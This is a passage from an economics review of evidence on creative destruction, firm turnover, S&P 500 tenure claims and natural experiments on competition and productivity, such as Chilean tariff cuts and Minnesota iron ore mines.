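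Klenow and Li use the size of establishments to distinguish takeovers of existing products from the introduction of new ones and from obsolescence. They assume that products are taken over at random, so an establishment that replaces another should usually be about average in size. Most new establishments are much smaller, which suggests that they introduced new products. Most establishments that close are also small, which suggests that their products had become obsolete rather than been taken over by a rival.

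On average over 1982–2013, about 60% of growth came from firms improving their own products, 27% from new products and 13% from creative destruction. The table divides these shares by firm age, counted from the opening of the firm's first establishment.

| Age of firm in years | Share of workers | Share of growth | From own-product improvement | From new products | From creative destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
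| 0 | 3.3% | 30.3% | 0% | 23.0% | 7.2% |
| 1–5 | 13.4% | 18.9% | 17.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 6–10 | 11.2% | 9.7% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 11 or more | 72.1% | 41.1% | 34.6% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Firms aged 0 to 5 produced about half of all growth with under a fifth of the workers. Firms with 5,000 or more workers employed 25% of the workforce but produced only 11% of growth, while firms with fewer than 20 workers employed 21% and produced 62%.

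These estimates probably exaggerate the gap between small and large firms. Klenow and Li sort firms by their employment in the previous year, so a firm that shrank temporarily counts as small, and its recovery counts as innovation by a small firm. Some large firms did far better than the average for their size. Using a different database for 1996–2005, they credit Walmart with 0.8% of American productivity growth, about twice its share of employment.

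Older firms mattered more when the growth rate changed. Productivity growth rose from 1.15% a year in 1982–95 to 2.82% in 1996–2005, then fell to 1.03%. Firms aged 11 or more account for 70% of the rise and 59% of the fall, and firms' improvements to their own products account for most of both. Old firms can evidently improve much faster when there is something new to adopt, although the estimates don't show what that was.

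### Young firms as the product of turnover

Both studies find that firms' improvements to their own products are the largest source of growth, but their estimates of young firms' contribution differ by a factor of about two. Garcia-Macia and colleagues attribute between 21% and 32% of growth to firms less than five years old, depending on the decade.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the assumption in Garcia-Macia and colleagues' model that young firms are no better than old ones at improving a given product. Under that assumption, the rapid growth of young firms cannot count as faster improvement. Klenow and Li estimate the rate of improvement separately for each age and size. Among firms with fewer than 20 workers, those aged 1 to 5 produced 14.1% of growth with 6.1% of workers, and those aged 11 or more produced 11.6% with 8.3%. Growth per worker was therefore about 65% higher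 in the younger group.

If Klenow and Li are right, most improvement happens inside firms, but a lot of it happens inside young firms. Turnover could then matter a great deal even if new firms rarely displace old ones directly, because it maintains the supply of young firms.

Suppose nobody started a firm for six years, and the 17% of workers who would have been in young firms worked in older ones instead. If growth per worker in older firms stayed the same, productivity growth would fall from 1.64% a year to about 1.0%. This simple calculation could overstate the loss, because existing firms might open the shops and restaurants that new firms would have opened. It could understate the loss if older firms improve partly because young ones threaten them, or if they eventually run out of ideas to borrow from new firms.

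These results partly support the claim that firms stop improving as they age. In Klenow and Li's estimates, growth per worker falls steadily with age, but firms aged 11 or more still produce two fifths of all growth, mostly by improving their existing products. Liu (2021), in *Firm Dynamics and Innovation*, uses a different method, based on the sales of the largest firms, and also finds that own-product improvement plays a large role. However, that study explains changes in the top firms' share of sales, not the sources of productivity growth.

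### How much depends on the assumptions

Garcia-Macia and colleagues re-estimated their results under different assumptions, as did Klenow and Li. Their estimates of the share of growth from creative destruction range from 11% to 49%.

| Estimate | Own-product improvement | New products | Creative destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues, 2003–13 | 73% | 5% | 23% |
| The same, without establishments that changed owner | 76% | 4% | 20% |
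| The same, with changes over one year instead of five | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| The same, adjusted using manufacturers' output | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| The same, adjusted using manufacturers' productivity | 41% | 10% | 49% |
| Klenow and Li, 1982–2013 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| The same, with all firms aged 0–5 as entrants | 43% | 40% | 17% |

This method uses employment to measure quality, so it would class a firm that improves while shedding workers, as many American steel mills did, as falling behind. Dosi and colleagues also found that firms with high productivity do not generally grow faster, which fits poorly with a model in which firms with the best products always gain the most workers.

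When Garcia-Macia and colleagues used manufacturing productivity data to estimate how employment would have changed, creative destruction's share of growth rose to 49%. A firm's productivity varies more than its employment, because firms don't hire or fire with every change in productivity. But errors in the productivity data would also look like large swings, and the model's cubing magnifies them. The 49% is therefore more useful as a sign of how uncertain this share is than as a better estimate of it.

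Klenow and Li prefer employment to revenue per worker as a measure of innovation because revenue per worker may not rise at all when a firm innovates. Walmart's revenue per worker grew little while its workforce grew enormously, and its innovation may have been to bring an efficient kind of shop to more towns. In their model, revenue per worker is the same in every firm, so it can't be used to identify which firms innovate.

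Klenow and Li's method treats each establishment as one product, which is reasonable for a chain of restaurants. The assumption also fits one result from Garcia-Macia and colleagues. When they left out establishments that opened or closed, the five-year rate of job creation fell from 32.5% to 10.1%, so most large swings in employment do involve openings and closures. The assumption works less well in manufacturing, where they found almost three times as many products as establishments. If an existing factory launches a product that takes a rival's customers, Klenow and Li's method records an own-product improvement, so their figure of 13% for creative destruction is probably too low.

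Garcia-Macia and colleagues assume that an improvement is worth the same on average whether a product's owner or a rival makes it. Each group's share of the growth from better existing products therefore depends only on how often it makes improvements. In the first decade, owners made 69% of these improvements and rivals made 31%. If a rival's improvement were worth twice as much as an owner's and the frequencies stayed the same, rivals would account for 47% of this growth instead of 31%.

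Klenow and Li drop this assumption. They estimate that a new firm's takeover improves quality by about 18%, but they infer so few takeovers that creative destruction still contributes little. Neither study allows for other firms learning more from a young firm's innovations than from an old firm's, as Akcigit and Kerr's evidence from patent citations suggests they do.

Klenow and Li's main estimate counts growth after a firm's first year as own-product improvement, but a new restaurant may take several years to hire staff and find customers even if its food never changes. When they treated firms as entrants until the age of five, own-product improvement fell from 60% of growth to 43%. The contribution of firms aged 0 to 5 stayed at 49%, because the change only reclassifies their growth. If much of that early growth comes from finding customers rather than from innovation, however, the 49%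 is too high.

Klenow and Li estimate that the closing of obsolete establishments reduced growth by an average of about 0.8 percentage points a year. They spread this loss proportionally over all three types of innovation. Subtracting it from new products alone would roughly cancel their contribution to growth. This helps explain why Garcia-Macia and colleagues, who infer the number of new products from net employment growth, find that new products contribute so little. The contribution of young firms depends less on how the loss is allocated. If the loss is instead assigned to the age group of the firms whose establishments closed, a rough calculation still puts the share of growth from firms aged 0 to 5 at about half.

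Own-product improvement is the largest source of growth in most of these versions, but the estimates don't reliably put its share above half. The mix of sources also seems to vary with circumstances. In the information technology sector, Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that creative destruction supplied 17% of productivity growth in 1983–93, 36% during the boom of 1993–2003 and 15% afterwards. They warn that the method assumes steady growth within each decade, which is a poor description of a boom.

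### What product records add

*Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts* (Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues, 2026) checks some of this directly, using product records from 2010 to 2019 for French manufacturers with at least 20 employees or €5 million in revenue. The records divide manufacturing into about 4,500 products, with separate categories for after-shave lotions and for after-shave foams and gels.

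Old firms added products almost as fast as young ones. For every 100 products they already made, firms aged up to five years added about 8.0 a year and firms over 50 years old added about 7.4. Revenue growth on a given product slowed by about one percentage point with each year that a firm had made it. Growth seems to depend more clearly on the age of the product than on the age of the firm. Young firms may therefore grow rapidly partly because their products are new, an advantage that an old firm can match by launching new products.

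This is some of the best evidence against the idea that firms inevitably lose the ability to renew themselves, but it has limits. Products count as new if they are new to the firm, so some may imitate products already on sale. The old firms are also survivors, and firms that stopped renewing themselves may have closed.

In an average year, fewer than 5% of firms accounted for over 76% of product launches, because a few firms added many products at once. For example, the cosmetics company Laboratoire Science & Nature had made only a handful of products since the 1980s. In the mid-2010s it found a way to use mineral-rich seawater in skincare and expanded its range several-fold. Firms that opened no new establishments also had such bursts, which is further evidence against treating each establishment as one product.

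Berlingieri and colleagues report that gaining and losing products explains 88% of the variation in firms' revenue growth over five years. Average revenue growth over that period was 2.7%, with new products adding 9.4 percentage points, discontinued products subtracting 8.6 and continuing products adding 2.0. Product turnover therefore mostly determines which firms grow and which shrink, but much of the average growth comes from products that firms keep making.

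Incumbents also accounted for a larger share of displacement than Garcia-Macia and colleagues found in the United States. In Berlingieri and colleagues' model, which treats each new product as a takeover, incumbents take over about 7.0% of products a year and entrants 3.7%. Firms with at least 16 products produce 29% of the growth from product creation, compared with 13% in a version where firms add products one at a time instead of in bursts. These shares exclude firms' improvements to their own products, so they are not directly comparable with Klenow and Li's 11% for the largest employers.

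### Growth missing from official statistics

Measured growth may understate the contribution of replacement. To calculate real growth, statisticians have to separate higher prices from better products. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018) explain in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* that when a new producer's better product drives an old one off the market, statisticians usually assume that prices changed at the same rate as for surviving products. This understates growth if the new product improves on the old one by more than surviving products typically improve.

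Suppose 90% of spending in cafés goes to ones that stay open and raise their prices by 3% without getting better. The other 10% goes to new cafés that replaced old ones and are so much better that the price of a given quality fell by 7%. Statisticians record 3% inflation for all of them, but the true average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2%, so they miss one percentage point of growth.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019) estimated the missing growth from the market share of surviving establishments. If replacements are better than the statistics show, customers should move to them and the survivors should lose market share. Their published estimate of missing growth is about half a percentage point a year between 1983 and 2013, mostly in hotels and restaurants rather than manufacturing. In an earlier version (2017), they put it at 0.6 points or more and attributed most of it to creative destruction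 rather than new products.

Missing growth of half a percentage point a year is large compared with measured growth of about 1.8%. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that own-product improvement averaged about 64% of measured growth over the three decades. If all the missing growth came from creative destruction and new products, that share would fall to about 50%. This adjustment is probably too large, because Garcia-Macia and colleagues infer the split from job flows, which reflect customers' choices whether or not statisticians record the improvement. Missing growth did not accelerate much after 2005, so it cannot explain the slowdown in measured growth since then.

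### Takeovers as a spur to incumbents

Klenow (2025), in *Sustained growth through creative destruction*, gives creative destruction a prominent role, although his own main estimates attribute no more than about 28% of economy-wide growth to it. He notes that American firms that shrink or close shed over 30% of all jobs in five years, mostly to close competitors, and that improvement that doesn't displace rivals can't explain this alone. Creative destruction can account for much of this job loss but a smaller share of growth because taking over a rival's product moves far more jobs than an equally valuable improvement to a firm's own product. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues used one-year changes for 2003–13, firms in their first year accounted for 31% of new jobs but only 9% of productivity growth.

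Klenow also reports that American industries with more entry, exit and job creation tend to have faster growth in labour productivity. He suggests that creative destruction may contribute indirectly by pushing incumbents to improve their own products. Like productivity accounts, these estimates don't show what prompts improvements. Own-product improvement added almost the same amount to growth each year in 2003–13 as in 1983–93, while the contribution of creative destruction fell by about a third. If takeovers were the main spur to own-product improvement, it should have slowed as they became rarer. This is weak evidence against a strong indirect effect, because much else changed over those years and incumbents may keep improving their products for as long as they fear a takeover, even if takeovers are rare.

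## Statistics on how long firms last and how many new ones appear

Many business writers believe that companies replace one another faster than they used to, and they usually cite how long companies stay in the S&P 500. A committee at S&P Dow Jones Indices chooses the index's 500 large companies from those listed on American stock exchanges. The best-known figures come from a 2012 report by Innosight, a consulting firm that Clayton Christensen co-founded. According to the report, as summarized by Value Investing World (2014), average tenure in the index fell from 61 years in 1958 to 18 in 2012.

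Innosight's later reports give different figures. The table compares the 2012 report with Innosight's 2016 summary, the 2018 report that Wladawsky-Berger (2020) quotes, and a 2021 report on the website of Huron, another consulting firm. It also includes an earlier version of the claim, from *Creative destruction* (2001) by the consultants Foster and Kaplan.

| Report | Tenure in past years | Forecast |
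|---|---|---|
| Foster and Kaplan, 2001 | 65 years for companies in a 1920s index, 10 in 1998 | At most a third of major companies survive the next 25 years |
| Innosight, 2012 | 61 in 1958, 25 in 1980, 18 in 2012 | 75% of the index replaced by 2027 |
| Innosight, 2016 | 33 in 1965, 20 in 1990 | 14 years by 2026, about half the index replaced in ten years |
| Innosight, 2018 | 33 in 1964, 24 in 2016 | 12 years by 2027, about half the index replaced in ten years |
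| Innosight, 2021 | 30–35 in the late 1970s | 15–20 years in the 2020s |

The figures for past years suggest that tenure was getting longer by the time Innosight forecast that it would collapse, rising from 10 years in 1998 to 18 in 2012 and 24 in 2016. The reports may have used different methods, in which case their figures would not belong in one series. The asset manager Apollo combines them in a chart, *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining*, which runs from 61 years in 1958 to 33 in 1965 and eventually to 15 in 2026. The last figure seems to be one of Innosight's forecasts.

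### Converting replacements into years

The figure of 61 years cannot be the time that members had actually spent in the index. S&P's first index began in 1926 with 90 companies and grew to 500 only in 1957, so in 1958 no company could have been a member for more than 32 years. The figure is probably a projection from the number of companies replaced each year. If an index has 500 members and replaces R of them every year, average tenure settles at

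T = 500 / R

A tenure of 61 years therefore means about eight replacements a year. Foster and Kaplan call their 10-year figure for 1998 an "anticipated" tenure, which suggests they also projected it from turnover of about 50 replacements a year.

The formula works only if turnover stays the same for decades. A year with few changes to the index produces a very long projected tenure and a year with many mergers produces a short one, even if neither is a good guide to how long companies will last. The index may have had unusually few changes in 1958 because S&P had only just chosen its 500 companies.

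The table shows the turnover implied by each average tenure, T, in years. The last column assumes that every company has the same chance of leaving each year, so the share replaced in ten years is 1 − e^(−10/T).

| Average tenure in years | Replacements a year | Share of the index replaced in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 8 | 15% |
| 33 | 15 | 26% |
| 24 | 21 | 34% |
| 18 | 28 | 43% |
| 14 | 36 | 51% |
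| 12 | 42 | 57% |

### Changes to the index through 2026

Turnover has never settled near the level that the forecasts require. Preston (2025), in *Quarterly Changes May Not Be Constant*, counted nearly 800 changes to the index since 1995, or about 26 a year, which corresponds to a tenure of 19 years. Recent years have mostly had fewer changes, with 20 each in 2018 and 2019 and 18 in 2020, according to the report on Huron's website.

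The S&P 500 will have 22 new members in 2026, which corresponds to an average tenure of about 23 years. A 12-year tenure would require almost twice as many changes every year. The 22 include three companies announced late in the year, in S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SharkNinja Set to Join S&P 500* (2026) and *Cheniere Energy and Roivant Sciences Set to Join S&P 500* (2026). Cheniere and Roivant will replace Alexandria Real Estate Equities and the fertilizer company Mosaic on December 21, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Set to Add Cheniere Energy and Roivant Sciences* (2026).

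Innosight's 2016 forecast that half of the S&P 500 would be replaced within ten years was too high. Of the 500 companies in the index at the start of December 2026, 153, or about 31%, had joined since the beginning of 2017. That is slightly below the average of 36% for ten-year periods since 1980, a Goldman Sachs estimate quoted in *The S&P 500 experiences a ton of turnover* (Ro, 2024). The 2012 forecast, that 75% would change by 2027, looks even less accurate, since only 217 of the present members, or 43%, have joined since the start of 2012. The 31% and 43% figures are themselves a little too high, because they count some companies that had left the index and returned.

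We can also measure tenure directly. The companies in the index in December 2026 had been there for an average of about 24 years, the same as Innosight's figure for 2016. This average counts each company's time in the index so far, while T in the formula is the whole time a company spends there. The two averages are equal if turnover is steady and every company has the same chance of leaving.

The second condition does not hold, because some companies, such as Coca-Cola and several electric utilities, evidently face a much lower risk of leaving the index than others. If 5% of members had left at random every year since March 1957, only about 15 of the original 500 would remain, but 52 of today's members have been in the index since then. An average is therefore a poor guide to any one company.

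Index turnover was probably faster in the late 1990s than in the 1960s, but it has since slowed, so it does not support the claim that replacement is speeding up now.

### Leaving the index without failing

Most companies that leave the S&P 500 have not been driven out by a better competitor. In a reply to Foster, S&P Dow Jones Indices attributed about two-thirds of exits to mergers and acquisitions. In most of these deals, both the buyer and the company it bought were in the index. If one member buys another for its technology, the index needs a new member to fill the empty place, even though the acquired company's products, factories and staff may all remain under the new owner.

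Preston more recently estimated that corporate events such as mergers have caused about 70% of exits since 1995. An earlier Preston article, *What Drives S&P 500 Rebalance Turnover?* (2023), lists the other events as spinoffs, restructurings and regulators seizing failed banks. If 25 companies leave in a typical year, the remaining 30% comes to seven or eight. At that rate, an average company would stay for more than 60 years before it shrank too much or the committee dropped it for some other reason. This calculation understates failure because some companies already in trouble sell themselves to a rival. S&P's suggestion of counting only companies that shrink or go bankrupt has the same weakness.

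A company can also leave the index by going private. Dell left in 2013, when its founder and a private equity firm bought it, and rejoined in 2024. A longevity study that follows the index would record an exit and an entry, even though Dell kept making computers throughout.

S&P's rules for choosing companies also affect turnover in the index. S&P admitted banks and insurers in 1976, which pushed out other companies. In 2002 it removed seven foreign companies, including Unilever and Royal Dutch Petroleum, because it had decided to keep only American ones. The size requirement rises with the stock market, so a company can grow and still fall behind. The cutoff was about $6 billion, according to the 2018 Innosight report quoted in *Declining Corporate Longevity* (2018). By June 2025, a company needed a market value of at least $20.5 billion to join.

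The committee also limits turnover on purpose. Breakingviews reported in *Rare S&P 500 stasis reflects key investing tenet* (2025) that the committee made no changes at its regular review in June 2025 and passed over 27 eligible companies, including the online car dealer Carvana, which joined six months later. Preston explains that members that no longer meet the entry criteria do not automatically lose their places. This helps explain why turnover in 2020, measured by market value, was close to its long-term average of about 4% despite the pandemic. The slow turnover of recent years could partly reflect the committee's caution, and the index is a poor measure of firm replacement whether its turnover rises or falls.

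New members of the index are often old companies. Of the 19 that joined between January and November 2026, ten date from 2001 or earlier. The ten include Casey's, a convenience store chain, and Ferguson, a plumbing supplies distributor founded in 1953. Two others, FedEx Freight and Honeywell Aerospace, were parts of companies already in the index.

### The risk of disappearing at different ages

A wider group of companies gives a better idea of whether firms become more likely to die as they age. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied 26,561 companies traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in Compustat, a financial database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them. A firm founded in 1900 that first appeared in the database in 1980 counts as new in 1980.

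They found that the risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age. If that risk is λ (lambda) a year, the share of companies still alive after t years is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

and half of them have gone after ln 2 / λ years. One of their estimates puts λ at 0.058, which gives a half-life of about 12 years. About 31% of companies would then survive for 20 years and about 5% for 50. Two methods that do not assume a constant risk gave half-lives of 10.5 and 10.8 years.

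Another method gave a lifespan of only seven years, because it counted just the companies that both appeared and disappeared during the study. It left out almost 7,000 companies that were still reporting sales in 2009, including many of the longest-lived. Averaging the ages at death of people born since 1950 would make human lives look short for the same reason.

Fewer companies disappeared in their first few years than a constant risk would imply, perhaps because they had just raised money by selling shares. More companies than expected also seem to last a very long time. The curve that best fits the full data levels off with about 7% of companies still alive, but 60 years of records are not enough to tell whether these would last indefinitely.

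These results count against the idea that companies become steadily more likely to fail as they age. They are weaker evidence about individual firms, because weak firms disappear first. Suppose half of all firms have a constant 10% risk of failing each year and the other half a constant 2% risk. The average risk starts at 6%, but after 20 years most of the weak firms have gone and the average has fallen to about 3%. If the average stays at 6%, the risk to individual firms must be rising. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they first appeared lasted longer, so risks do differ between firms, and the risk to individual firms could rise somewhat with age even if the average stays constant.

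As in the S&P 500, most of these disappearances were not clear failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of them, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 15% of companies stopped being listed, about 3% went private and 28% disappeared for reasons recorded as "other" in the database. Daepp and colleagues found that a company's risk of being merged or acquired was roughly the same at any age, as was its combined risk of disappearing for any other reason.

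The study pools six decades, so its half-life does not show whether companies disappear faster than they used to. BCG's *Die Another Day* (2015) uses similar data and reports that the lifespan of listed American companies nearly halved in three decades. It defines lifespan as the average age of the companies that died in each five-year period, which can fall even when no company's risk of disappearing has changed. Suppose a stock market has 1,000 companies aged 40 and 1,000 aged 5, and 6% of each group disappear. Their average age at death is 22.5. If 2,000 more five-year-old companies join and the risk stays at 6%, the average falls to about 14.

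BCG, another consulting firm, also argues that the risk itself has risen, and this objection doesn't apply to that argument. But Daepp and colleagues found that almost no companies disappear from Compustat in its first 20 years, because of how its compilers gathered the old records. Any comparison that uses these records and begins in the 1950s or 1960s will therefore make early companies look safer than they were.

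### New employers and the movement of jobs

Most companies never list on a stock exchange, so the broadest evidence comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics, which cover nearly all private employers. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use them to measure how employment at new firms grew as computers spread. By 1998, firms that had first hired workers in 1978 or later had 42% of employees. Each year on average between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added 2.78 million jobs, while all older firms together lost almost a million.

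Part of that contrast follows from the definitions, since a firm cannot cut jobs before it has any. But although many new firms closed, the survivors grew enough that each year's group of entrants still had about 80% of its original employment five years later.

Replacement remains substantial, but it has slowed over several decades. In the Census figures, firms less than a year old made up about 13% of American employers around 1980 and about 8% in the 2010s. Job reallocation, the sum of jobs created and destroyed each year as a share of employment, fell from roughly a third to roughly a quarter over the same period. Both trends contradict the claim that replacement has been speeding up across the economy. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that the fall in entry also reduced new firms' contribution to growth.

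Slower firm turnover does not necessarily mean slower improvement. As national chains replace independent shops, for example, fewer whole firms open and close, so creative destruction can leave an industry with less turnover. Job reallocation figures also exclude cases where a firm replaces its products or methods without changing its number of workers.

### Whether leading firms lose their places

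American data suggest that for a while the largest firms overtook one another more often even as entry fell, but that this later stopped. In a 2020 study of industry leaders, the economist James Bessen and colleagues found that the risk of a leading firm losing its rank rose for several decades from 1970 but dropped sharply after 2000. They linked much of the drop to large firms' heavy spending on their own software, which smaller rivals could not easily match. Turnover in the S&P 500 was also high in the late 1990s and lower afterwards.

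Comparisons of two distant dates are more dramatic, but they don't show whether turnover is accelerating. S&P Global notes that none of the index's largest companies in June 1977 were still among the largest in January 2026. A slow, steady rate of replacement would produce the same result over almost half a century.

Companies that take over the top places are not necessarily young. Mind Matters (2021) reports that only 17 of the 100 largest companies on *Fortune* magazine's 1955 list remained in the top 100 in 2020, yet the group's average age had risen from 63 years to 100. If start-ups had taken most of the places, the average should have fallen. Some of the change occurred because *Fortune* ranked only industrial companies until the mid-1990s, then added banks, insurers and retailers, many of them old. Mergers alone can also raise the average, because a merged company may trace its age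 to its oldest predecessor.

### The rise in business applications since 2020

The strongest evidence that replacement may be speeding up again is the recent rise in business applications. Americans filed about 3.5 million in 2019 and about 5.4 million in 2021, according to the Census Bureau, and the annual total stayed above 5 million through 2024. The Bureau counts requests for the tax number that a business needs before it can hire, and most applicants never employ anyone. Applications that looked likely to lead to a business with employees also rose, but by a smaller proportion.

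Artificial intelligence may be adding to the increase. Esposito and Zhang cite studies of business applications and registrations that found 10% to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can do many of the tasks involved in founding a company. But when Esposito and Zhang looked at jobs created and destroyed at American workplaces through the first quarter of 2026, they found no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models.

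They argue that we should expect this early on, because payroll data record job cuts at existing firms promptly, but new firms need time to develop a product and hire. They acknowledge that the result would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. Even if more of the new businesses start hiring, that would show only faster entry, unless those businesses also took customers from existing firms, which would show faster replacement.

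## Natural and field experiments on competition, entry and firm improvement

To find out how much rivals affect incumbents, economists use natural experiments, which are cases where competition changed for reasons incumbents did not control, such as a court settlement, a tariff cut or a slump on another continent. They compare incumbents before and after the change, ideally alongside similar firms that it did not affect. In a field experiment, researchers make the change themselves and choose at random which firms receive it.

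### Opening a protected market

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. From the late 1960s, regulators gradually let customers connect other makers' equipment, and in 1984 an antitrust settlement broke AT&T up. Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, followed the industry's plants through these changes. Productivity grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to the more productive plants.

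To measure a plant's productivity, economists estimate how much its workers, materials and machines would normally produce, and count any output above that as productivity. Olley and Pakes dealt with two errors in the usual estimates. Managers who know that their plant is doing well hire more people, so the usual method overstates how much workers add to output. Plants with little capital also close sooner when they do badly, so the small plants that remain are unusually productive, and the method understates how much capital adds. Olley and Pakes used investment to infer productivity. If two plants have the same age and capital but one invests more, its managers probably expect it to be more productive. They also accounted for each plant's chance of closing.

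The main weakness of Olley and Pakes's study is that it covers one industry and has no comparison group. Electronic switches were replacing mechanical ones in the same years, so capital might have moved between plants even without deregulation. The study also follows plants rather than firms, so it doesn't show how much of the capital went to new firms.

Pavcnik (2002), in *Trade Liberalization, Exit, and Productivity Improvements*, used a similar method but had a comparison group. Chile cut its tariffs, which were often above 100% in 1974, to a uniform 10% by 1979. Pavcnik followed manufacturing plants with at least ten workers from 1979 to 1986, and compared plants that competed with imports to plants whose products are seldom traded across borders. Productivity rose 3% to 10% more in the plants that competed with imports.

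Chilean manufacturing became about 19% more productive over the seven years. Resources moving to more productive plants accounted for 12.7 points of this, and a rise in the simple average of plants' productivity accounted for the other 6.6. The 6.6 points include some replacement, because the average rises when plants with below-average productivity close. About 35% of the plants open in 1979 had closed by 1986, and closing plants were about 8% less productive than the others. On a rough calculation, their closure alone would have raised the average by nearly 3 points.

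It is hard to tell how much of this was due to trade, because Pavcnik's data begin when the tariff cuts were almost complete. A severe recession in 1982–83 also closed plants that might otherwise have survived free trade.

In Colombia, tariffs fell by different amounts in different sectors, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Trade Reforms and Market Selection* reports that where foreign competition increased more, a plant's productivity mattered more for whether it closed. The reform therefore helped remove the least productive plants. It also raised productivity at incumbents, so here too replacement accounted for only part of the gain.

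### Replacement that selects badly

An incumbent can avoid being replaced by buying the firm that threatens it. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, a monopolist may patent a technology and leave it unused. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for similar behaviour among drug companies. They found that buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with their existing products. The difference was larger when the buyer had few competitors or many years left on its own patent, which is when a new rival would reduce its profits most.

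"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that in 5.3% to 7.4% of the pharmaceutical acquisitions it studies, the buyer wanted to shut down the target's project. These deals were especially common just below the size threshold for antitrust scrutiny.

The evidence fits less well with the explanation that most experimental drugs fail anyway and a company with a similar product may recognize a bad one sooner, because a buyer's expertise doesn't depend on how long its patent has left. The overall loss of innovation is harder to estimate, since the prospect of selling to an incumbent also encourages people to start drug companies, and over nine in ten acquisitions apparently weren't made to shut down a competing drug.

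Recessions close many firms at once, and economists disagree about whether they close the right ones. Schumpeter thought recessions served "to reconstruct each time the economic system on a more efficient plan". In 1994 Caballero and Hammour turned this idea into a model in which recessions speed up the replacement of old equipment. Bajo, Bennhoff and Ferrari review several objections in *Not-So-Cleansing Recessions* (2026). Recessions may leave workers in jobs that suit them less well, or keep very productive firms from starting. Firms started in recessions also stay smaller than those started in good times.

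Bajo and colleagues' own data support part of Schumpeter's view. In Spain, new firms were about as productive as closing firms between 2002 and 2006, but clearly more productive during the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009. American manufacturing seems to have been different. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2016), in *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, found that jobs had moved to more productive plants faster in earlier downturns, but that in the Great Recession this movement slowed and contributed less to productivity. Perhaps this was because a credit shortage can close a productive young firm as easily as an unproductive old one.

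Bajo and colleagues add a different objection, which applies even if a recession removes exactly the worst firms. Each firm in their model makes a different product, so when firms disappear, buyers have less variety. Two numbers determine whether the economy gains in the long run:

- σ (sigma) measures how readily buyers switch between products. In the simplest version of the model, a 1% fall in the number of firms raises average productivity by about 1/(σ − 1) percent.
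- q measures the value of variety. The same 1% fall reduces output by about q percent.

The economy therefore gains only if q is less than 1/(σ − 1). Bajo and colleagues estimate that σ is 5.8 in the median industry, which makes 1/(σ − 1) about 0.21, and that q is between 0.51 and 0.63. If a recession permanently removed 10% of firms, higher average productivity would raise output by 2.2%, but the loss of variety would lower it by 5% to 6%, for a net fall of 3% to 4%.

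The result depends heavily on q, which Bajo and colleagues infer from how much an industry's output rises when foreign demand increases. If output rises for reasons unrelated to variety, such as fuller use of existing machines, their estimate of q is too high. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that higher average productivity among firms makes the economy more productive.

### Iron ore mines that had no foreign competitors

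Rivals can also change an industry without taking over its market. For nearly a century, only mines around the Great Lakes supplied iron ore to the region's steelmakers, because foreign ore cost too much to ship. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, studied what happened when the mines lost this protection.

The main potential competitor was Brazil, which sold much of its ore to Europe. A Brazilian mine would gain by shipping to Chicago only if the price there, minus freight, was higher than the European price, minus freight. In 1994, for example, ore sold for $38.03 a ton in Europe, and freight from Brazil cost $6.50 to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago. The Chicago price therefore had to exceed

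38.03 + (24.35 − 6.50) = $55.88

before Brazilian ore would arrive. Local mines could charge up to 47% more than the European price without attracting it.

In the early 1980s, steel production fell sharply in Europe and the United States, and the European price of ore fell with it. In Chicago, Brazilian ore would have cost over 20% more than local ore in the late 1970s, but over 20% less a few years later. The mines had little influence over these changes, so the episode is a good natural experiment. Owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and closed the others for months at a time while they considered shutting them for good.

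Output per hour in the American industry changed little during the 1970s but doubled between 1980 and 1987, and the Brazilian threat receded. Schmitz used a formula like FHK to divide up the gain at the eight Minnesota mines that made pellets, a processed form of ore.

| Period | Growth in output per hour | Share from improvement within mines | Share from shifts between open mines | Share from closures |
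|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–84 | 55% | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| 1980–87 | 122% | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 1980–90 | 101% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 1980–95 | 120% | 101% | −1% | 0% |

No new mine opened in these years. Nearly all the improvement came from the same mines, and many of their workers had been there before the crisis.

Most of the improvement came from changes in work practices. Before the crisis, machine operators had to wait for a repair worker to replace a fuse or tighten a bolt. Repair workers were divided into almost 30 job categories, and a welder could not do a pipefitter's task. Changing drivers could leave a truck idle for 15 to 30 minutes, because a van had to take one driver back to a fixed meeting point and return with the next.

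After the crisis, operators did simple repairs themselves, and some mines reduced the number of repair categories to a handful. Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, estimated that it needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators who maintained their own machines. Repair work there fell from over half of all hours to about 28%. Machines also ran for more of the day, so the mines got more from their equipment and fuel as well as their workers. In Canada, total factor productivity rose by 48% between 1981 and 1989.

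Schmitz found little support for other explanations. Investment was at a record low relative to output, and the workforce's age and education had barely changed. Mines in Australia and Brazil, which faced little pressure, became only slightly more productive in the 1980s, so the cause was not a new technology available to everyone. The American steel industry adopted far more new technology than the mines, yet its output per hour rose by only 63% from 1980 to 1988, compared with 103% in iron ore. Schmitz suggests that steel gained less because nobody doubted that some steelmakers would survive.

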